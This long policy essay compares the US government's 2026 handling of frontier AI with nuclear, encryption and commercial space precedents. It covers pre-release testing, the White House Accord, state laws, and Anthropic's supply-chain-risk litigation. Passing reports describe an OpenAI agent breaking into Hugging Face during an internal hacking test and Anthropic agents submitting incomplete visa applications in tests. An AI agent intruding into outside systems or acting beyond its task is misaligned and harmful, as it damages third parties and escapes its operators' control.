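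CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. It evaluates models before release for national security risks, mainly whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with major developers as voluntary.

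OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign review agreements with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The Commerce Department took down its web page about the new agreements soon after publishing it, which The Cairo Review interprets as a sign of how sensitive the subject was inside the government.

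### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that the revision cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30 but otherwise changed little.

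Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop classified tests of advanced hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet this definition.

The order then directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. It can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

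The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, so officials may see a model well before the public does. If a company plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, officials could start testing it on 30 January, two months before the public release.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not rule out such a requirement, because another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

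### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI launched its next models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable. OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do, and at the government's request it released them first to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the ...". Mayer Brown reports that OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards wider release in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

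OpenAI had received no order, but it had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and ongoing consultation around major launches, whether or not any rule requires it.

The repeatable process was ready by the order's deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August officials discussed the process with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

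Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If officials published a hacking test, developers could train their models for it, and attackers could use the results to choose which models to steal. Neither risk explains why officials can't publish the review procedure, including how long a review takes and what happens when a company disagrees with the result.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

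- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results and getting problems fixed

The Accord applies from training onward, so it covers a period that a review shortly before release would miss. But the government doesn't choose the auditor, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text sets no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

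The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. If Congress did so, the law would require companies to undergo audits, but they still wouldn't need approval to release a model.

### October to December 2026

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

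The task force is known to be considering one compulsory measure, a duty to report incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group's reported charter includes the question of whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get past safeguards. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials would learn about accidents sooner under such a duty, but it would not give them a decision to make before a model is released.

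Several members of Congress want to go further. The bill most like a launch licence is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model posed serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

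Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department's power would resemble the FAA's power to suspend a licence, except that AI companies would not need a licence.

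None of these bills had become law by 1 December. Democrats had just won both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

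### What the states require

While the federal government relied on voluntary measures, some states passed binding laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when releasing it.

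California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and to report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Illinois has added an audit requirement, which makes something like the Accord's third commitment a legal duty.

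None of the three requires a company to get a state official's approval before releasing a model. California comes closest by requiring a report at the time of release, but a developer can release the model as soon as it publishes the report.

The federal government may override these laws. Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have suspended state rules for three years. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand alongside a federal minimum.

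### Comparison with a launch licence

The table compares the existing arrangements with a launch licence. The column for state laws covers California and New York.

| Element | Launch licence | June 2026 order | White House Accord | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal duty** | Companies may not launch without one | None | None | Companies must publish and report, but need no approval |
| **Published criteria** | Yes, including a limit on expected casualties | No; the hacking tests are classified | Broad aims only | Companies publish their own safety plans |
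| **Deadline for a decision** | 180 days, with pauses for missing information | None; access lasts up to 30 days, but no decision has to follow | None | No decision to make |
| **Insurance** | Required, up to an amount the FAA calculates | None | None | None |
| **Accident investigation** | The company investigates under FAA oversight | None | Companies fix problems they find | Companies report serious incidents |
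| **Appeal** | A hearing, then the courts | None; the order creates no enforceable rights | None | No refusal to appeal against |

A rocket company that is denied a licence by the FAA can challenge that formal decision. An AI company that delays a release at the government's request has no refusal to challenge in court, because the delay was officially its own choice. Voluntary review is less burdensome than licensing when officials and the company agree, but it can leave the company with fewer rights if they disagree.

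None of the AI arrangements includes insurance. To set an amount of cover as the FAA does, an AI regulator would have to estimate the largest reasonably likely loss from, for example, a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Nobody has a record of past losses on which to base that estimate.

### Should Congress require a licence?

The argument for a statutory licence starts from June, when, according to the Cairo Review, officials, cloud companies and laboratories improvised a decision about Fable 5 and it was unclear who had authority over its release. A statute could name the agency in charge, make most of its criteria public, set it a deadline and let companies appeal. It would also have given Anthropic much longer to respond than the 90 minutes it had.

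The government also has resources that companies lack. OpenAI itself argues that no private company can match the government's access to classified intelligence, its secure computers or its expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Gottheimer says outside testing organizations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. These are good reasons for the government to test models, but whether officials should also be able to block a release depends on how reliable the tests are.

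Government reviewers have no agreed measure of risk for AI models. The FAA can reject a rocket if its expected casualties exceed 1 in 10,000. The NSA's tests may show that a model can break into a simulated network, but the harm also depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards work and how quickly defenders repair their software. Anthropic and the government disagreed about Fable 5 after looking at the same reported weakness. A licensing law would not have settled that disagreement, though it would have required officials to explain their decision.

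Gottheimer's bill partly avoids this problem because it calls for recommendations instead of a single risk score. But its treatment of late reviews could let through the models that most need checking if there is a shortage of qualified staff. The proposal for automatic approval of space missions has the same weakness.

Large firms may also find a licence easier to manage than small ones do. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about a private rulebook when the biggest companies met officials in August. Reviews after every substantial modification could be especially burdensome. If a company made such a change every three months and each review took the full 60 days, it would spend about two-thirds of its time waiting. Launch companies already face this problem, because most of the FAA's licensing work consists of changes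 to existing licences.

The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt small developers by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new model has none from the previous year and an open-weight model may never earn much. Requiring a licence to publish an open-weight model would also raise the free-speech problem from the encryption cases, since such a requirement closely resembles a prior restraint.

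The most serious objection to review before release is that a model can do harm before then. The FAA can check a rocket just before launch because it mainly endangers the public in flight, but an AI model can act on other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models, including one it had not released, had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, so it seems not to cover breaches like this one.

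A launch licence for AI would therefore have to begin before release. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something like this on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government power to block models that fail independent safety tests. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics, including Representative Greg Casar, replied that these measures would not stop the most dangerous advances and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

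Amodei is right about the timing, but his proposal would involve government officials in a company's daily work much more than the FAA does. Anthropic would also find such rules easier to meet than many rivals would, since it says it already does much of what he proposes. The evidence so far supports compulsory incident reports and government access to models before wide internal use. The evidence for a general power to block releases is weaker, because officials have not yet shown that they can define in advance what makes a model safe enough.

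### How the three precedents score

The riskiest prediction from the encryption precedent was that American companies would not need permission to sell a frontier model at home, and it was correct. Commercial space wrongly suggested that they would need a licence, and the nuclear monopoly wrongly suggested that they would need approval and normally wouldn't get it.

The encryption precedent's success is narrower than the verdict suggests. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 Sol to everybody in June, but agreed not to when officials asked. Encryption offers a parallel that the original table did not include. In the early 1980s, after the NSA had publicly argued for restrictions, academic cryptographers agreed to some voluntary review of their work. The NSA had no general power to forbid publication, just as it has none now to forbid the release of a model.

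Commercial space may yet prove the better precedent. If Congress passed Gottheimer's bill, a company would need a government review before releasing a model and could expect to proceed once it met the conditions. AI policy on permission would then match the commercial space precedent rather than the encryption one. Compulsory incident reporting, which the Super Intelligence Force is considering, would not change either comparison.

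## The government as a customer of AI and space companies

Officials can influence a company by buying, or declining to buy, its products, even when they can't refuse it permission. The US government has bought launches from SpaceX for almost two decades, and since 2025 it has signed large contracts with AI developers. It has also quarrelled publicly with an important supplier in each market.

### Buying flights instead of rockets

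NASA traditionally paid its contractors' costs plus a fee, and owned the spacecraft they built. If the work went over budget, NASA paid more. Starting in 2006, it instead paid SpaceX fixed sums, about $396 million in all, for reaching agreed milestones toward delivering cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX had to find the rest of the money, but it kept the rocket and could sell flights to other customers.

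In December 2008 NASA ordered cargo deliveries to the International Space Station, buying 12 flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and 8 from Orbital Sciences for $1.9 billion. SpaceX had first reached orbit that September, after three failures, and was nearly out of money. NASA's contracts kept the company in business for a few years.

NASA bought crew flights in the same way in 2014, awarding $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's capsule had thruster faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, so NASA brought it back empty, and its two astronauts came home the next year with SpaceX. Because the price was fixed, Boeing absorbed about $2 billion in overruns instead of taxpayers, but NASA still ended up depending on a single company.

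Military launches opened to competition later. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had most of this business until SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned launches among three companies: 28 for SpaceX (about $5.9 billion), 19 for United Launch Alliance ($5.4 billion) and 7 for Blue Origin ($2.4 billion).

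SpaceX's share of the whole market is larger by mass than by number of launches. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, calculate that it launched close to 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2014. They put its share of the American total at 94 percent. It carried out about half the world's launches in 2024. Both measures include its own satellites. In 2025, 72 percent of SpaceX's launches carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service.

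Starlink also made SpaceX less dependent on the government. A reusable rocket pays for itself only if it flies often, and outside customers didn't need enough flights, so SpaceX added its own by launching Starlink satellites. In June 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected revenue of about $15.5 billion that year, of which NASA would pay $1.1 billion, or 7 percent. Military contracts, some of them secret, would raise the government's share.

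That same month Musk fell out with President Trump, who suggested cancelling his companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon capsule, the only working American spacecraft NASA could use to carry astronauts to the space station, but he reversed himself within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel.

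Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the East India Companies, the chartered firms through which European states traded and ruled overseas. They argue that a state competing with foreign rivals hesitates to restrain a company it relies on, and usually acts only after a crisis. The comparison exaggerates SpaceX's independence, since the British East India Company could wage war and govern territory, while SpaceX needs a licence for each kind of launch. But their point about dependence fits the events of June 2025.

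### Starlink in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack knocked out much of the satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. A Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help, and SpaceX switched on Starlink within hours. SpaceX donated many of the first terminals, and governments, including those of the United States and Poland, paid for others. Ukrainian troops soon relied on the terminals to direct artillery and drones.

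In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet. Musk refused because he did not want SpaceX to take part in what he considered a major escalation. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage, then corrected himself, saying there had been none near Crimea. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage shut off over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that Ukrainian units lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Crimea refusal is better established because Musk confirmed it himself.

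In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had acted to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with Starlink, and that it had never meant the service for offensive purposes. The United States responded by becoming a customer, and the Defense Department confirmed in June 2023 that it had signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. SpaceX also sells a military version, Starshield, and lets the government decide how to use it.

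This case was easier for Washington than the later dispute with Anthropic, because SpaceX had refused a foreign army and American officials were themselves worried about escalation.

### The AI contracts of 2025

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Full payment was not guaranteed, and each maximum was about a thirtieth of SpaceX's launch award that spring. In August OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to civilian agencies for $1, plainly to win future customers rather than to earn revenue.

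Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The defence department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but never lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

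### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

Speaking for Anthropic, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He thought a promise to obey the law on surveillance was too weak, because AI made things possible that the law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's position.

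The department held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights. This is the usual rule for weapons; a company that sells missiles, for example, doesn't approve the targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, also said that Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A military would understandably reject that, but it is less clear why it couldn't then buy from someone else.

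Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with other agencies and anyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government make companies put its orders first, so using it would have treated Anthropic as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

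Nobody found out whether the Act could do this. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, points out that officials have mostly used it to redirect physical goods such as steel and medical supplies. Officials can specify a ventilator, but they can't specify precisely how a model should behave after retraining. However, the limits in the usage policy were only contract terms, so the government might have argued that it was demanding an existing product on different terms. Refusals trained into Claude would have been much harder to remove by order.

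Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that needed time to replace it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

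Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that its contract and technical safeguards ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". If OpenAI's description is right, the department was willing to accept similar limits in a different form, and the wording Anthropic wanted would have been only part of the quarrel.

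### Two laws and two courts

In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One concerns the military's sensitive information systems, and the other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, and the two courts reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The military systems law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage. The company also could not change or shut down the military's copies of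 Claude, and the department tests each new version before using it.

The government's conduct weakened its case further. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an e-mail about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". The NSA and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cites.

Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and removes Hegseth's order to contractors, but it does not oblige the department to buy Claude. The government had not defended the full breadth of Hegseth's order. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the department.

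The appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge to Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear further restrictions.

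By then the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, for the majority, it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply changed versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

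Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage. A commander has good reason to avoid a model that might refuse an order, but the department can deal with that by testing the model or choosing another. The majority's reasoning could also apply to companies other than Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*)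 predicted a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until the court acts, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department. The designation does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

### Who could do without whom

The table compares the two companies' positions when they quarrelled with the government, SpaceX in June 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026.

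| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival suppliers** | Two for military launches; no working American alternative for astronauts | Three with similar defence agreements |
| **Direct public revenue** | About 7% from NASA, plus military contracts | Less than 1% from its main defence agreement |
| **Terms of use** | Limited Ukraine's use of Starlink; leaves the use of Starshield to the government | Kept two limits, and the department excluded it |

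Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That was about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026, so it could afford to lose the department as a customer.

Losing the department's other suppliers as customers would have hurt Anthropic more than losing the department itself. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because defence contractors also use Claude, often for purely commercial work. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from its power over what other companies bought, and Judge Lin struck down the broadest use of that power.

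Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. But the best model changes often, and jhallard estimates that only three or four laboratories can produce one. An agency that excludes one of them will sometimes lack the best tool for a job, which may explain why officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic within weeks of banning the company. Still, an agency can replace a model in months, whereas it would need years to replace SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft.

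### Control without ownership

AI developers have earned their money more like encryption companies than like space companies. Federal contracts helped sustain SpaceX in its early years, but the leading AI developers grew mainly by selling to businesses and the public. The government also tried to use its purchasing power to influence encryption, buying thousands of Clipper telephones in the hope of setting a standard. But it never tried to cut a software company off from other customers for refusing its terms, so encryption offers no precedent for the government's attempt to do that to an AI developer.

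Under the precedent of the nuclear monopoly, the state would have directed production and taken the main product. The government did neither, and Anthropic stayed in private hands. But some people read the threats against the company as evidence of state control without ownership, which forecasters in 2024 called "soft nationalization". The government could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply a service it had refused to sell, and Hegseth's order would have decided whom it could sell to. A company facing both threats might comply without the state buying any shares, and its competitors would learn from watching. The export order against Anthropic that June makes this reading more plausible.

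Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the department neither invoked the Act nor got the contract it wanted. If the government had controlled the company, it would not have needed to threaten it in public. jhallard doubts that coercion would work for long, because senior researchers would leave, investors would be scared off, and officials would end up controlling a laboratory that had fallen behind. This prediction comes from a thought experiment with invented events. Anthropic released Mythos weeks after the ban, but the government never carried its coercion far enough to test the prediction.

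Lin distinguishes between contractual and sovereign power. The department acts as a customer when it stops buying Claude, but it uses sovereign power when it tells an aircraft maker not to use Claude in its accounts office. The September ruling lets the department exclude Claude from military work, but not from a contractor's other business. For now, the government has strong control over the terms on which companies enter the defence market and much weaker control over the companies themselves.

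## Which precedent fits the record best

Encryption yielded the most correct predictions about the five AI cases, commercial space yielded the second most, and the nuclear monopoly yielded none. The table has three rows on export rules because three of the cases tested predictions about them.

| Question | AI case | Nuclear monopoly | Encryption | Commercial space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | All five | Miss | Hit | Hit |
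| **Secrecy** | Model weights | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| **Export rules** | Chips | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| **Export rules** | Model weights | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| **Export rules** | Order against Anthropic | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| **Open publication** | Model weights | Miss | Hit, in part | No prediction |
| **Permission before release** | Government review | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| **The state as buyer** | Government purchases | Miss | Hit | Miss |
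| **Hits** | | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 |

None of the cases was mainly about secrecy. No law made AI research secret by default, and even the withdrawn rule on model weights did not restrict research papers.

Encryption's lead over space is smaller than it looks. Both precedents imply private ownership and no default secrecy, so those rows don't distinguish them. Only three rows match one precedent and contradict the other. Permission and government purchases match encryption, and chips match space. Publication slightly favours encryption, because that precedent correctly implied that developers could publish but wrongly implied that the government would first try to stop them.

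The nuclear monopoly came closest to matching the record on export rules, in two cases. One was the rule on model weights, which was not enforced, and the other was the first two weeks of the order against Anthropic.

A mixture of precedents fits the record better than any single one. Using the space answer on exports and the encryption answers on everything else gets six of the eight rows right. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a mixture picked after seeing the results can hardly do worse than its parts. Three precedents and six questions allow 3⁶, or 729, combinations of answers, and some were bound to fit well.

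A mixture of precedents needs a reason that doesn't depend on the results. One possible rule is that things officials can stop at a border follow the space precedent, while things anyone can copy follow encryption. This rule gives the same six hits. It also arguably predates most of the record, since Vermeer argued in 2024 that governments find physical assets much easier to control than software or knowledge. The rule fails on the order against Anthropic, because Fable 5 is software whose users never receive a copy.

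### The likenesses behind each analogy

A good score would mean more if the precedent resembled AI. Vermeer, of the research organization RAND, compared several technologies on the features he thought most relevant to governing them. The nuclear and encryption columns below show his answers. He did not study space, so the last two columns show his tests applied to rockets and satellites, and to frontier models.

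| Feature | Nuclear technology | Encryption | Rockets and satellites | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security or safety risks** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but experts disagree about how large |
| **Civilian and military uses** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **High barriers to entry** | Yes | No | Yes, though falling | High for training a model, low for copying a published one |
| **Physical assets that a government can control** | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not weights |

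Nuclear technology and encryption differ on the last two features, and AI partly resembles each. Training a frontier model is a bit like enriching uranium, because it takes a lot of money and equipment that few companies make. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model is more like PGP. This is probably why the two precedents together fit the record better than either does alone.

However, these features don't predict what a government will do. The United States licensed private rocket companies but took ownership of fissionable material, although rockets and nuclear technology have much the same features. Encryption had low barriers to entry and nothing physical to seize, and officials still treated it as a munition for about two decades. The features are more useful for judging how well a control will work and what burdens it will impose.

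That suits Vermeer's purpose, which was to advise governments rather than forecast what they would do. He thinks nuclear lessons may be useful if AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that officials can monitor. He mostly means international lessons, and has in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. He doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on frontier AI, since its belief in a lasting nuclear monopoly proved wrong in 1949.

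His warning about encryption applies if dangerous AI becomes cheap to develop. Officials would then be tempted to restrict the spread of software or model weights, and he tells them to be wary of policies that rely heavily on such restrictions. He also warns against policies that set national security against the economy, as the encryption controls did. He prefers the example of genetic engineering for this situation. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and resumed them under restrictions they had helped write at a conference in Asilomar, California.

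The Biden administration's rule on model weights only partly followed this advice. It exempted published weights, which avoided the kind of control that had failed against PGP. A control on closed weights would have had a better chance of working, because companies have their own reasons to keep those weights secret.

Vermeer's four features also leave out an important difference. All three precedents began inside the government or under its direction, and private companies took a larger part later. In AI, private companies led first and the government took a larger part later. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the lack of state involvement in AI is a departure from both nuclear weapons and space exploration. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, cite a count of 51 notable models that companies built in 2023, against two that governments built.

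None of the three histories shows what Washington does when private companies develop a technology it considers dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved a bomb project from one part of the government to another. Taking over an AI laboratory would mean taking a large business from its shareholders, which is harder for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the product is. This difference in initial ownership, more than anything about the technology, may explain why the government did not take ownership of AI as it did of nuclear technology.

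### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly write about international agreements, but their arguments also bear on whether the United States would take over its own AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues from three differences between AI and nuclear technology: how widely people can use the technology, whether anyone can keep others from getting it, and whether an older version is still worth having.

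Nuclear technology has few uses, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. Weapons overshadow the other uses of nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Klyman and Piliero add that inspectors can tell a civilian nuclear programme from a military one fairly well, because a power station can run without the bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium reprocessing that a weapon needs. AI has no such dividing line, since the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a terrorist design a nerve agent.

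The widespread civilian use of AI is a strong argument against expecting a government monopoly like the one on nuclear technology. In 1946 there was no civilian nuclear industry for the government to disrupt. A government that took over frontier models now would also take over a product that banks, hospitals and programmers use every day.

The argument about access is more doubtful. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, and the AI Frontiers essay argues that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, because the supply of the best ones depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most important machines. But the essay predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up, and it cites large-scale smuggling and better algorithms, which can reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

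Klyman and Piliero disagree on this point, although they too think the two technologies are more different than alike. Both technologies need finite physical inputs, which they consider the one similarity that helps people who want to control either. The evidence from the chip controls supports a position in between. American chips have proved hard to replace, but enough of them have reached Chinese laboratories that the controls seem to have slowed China's progress rather than stopped it.

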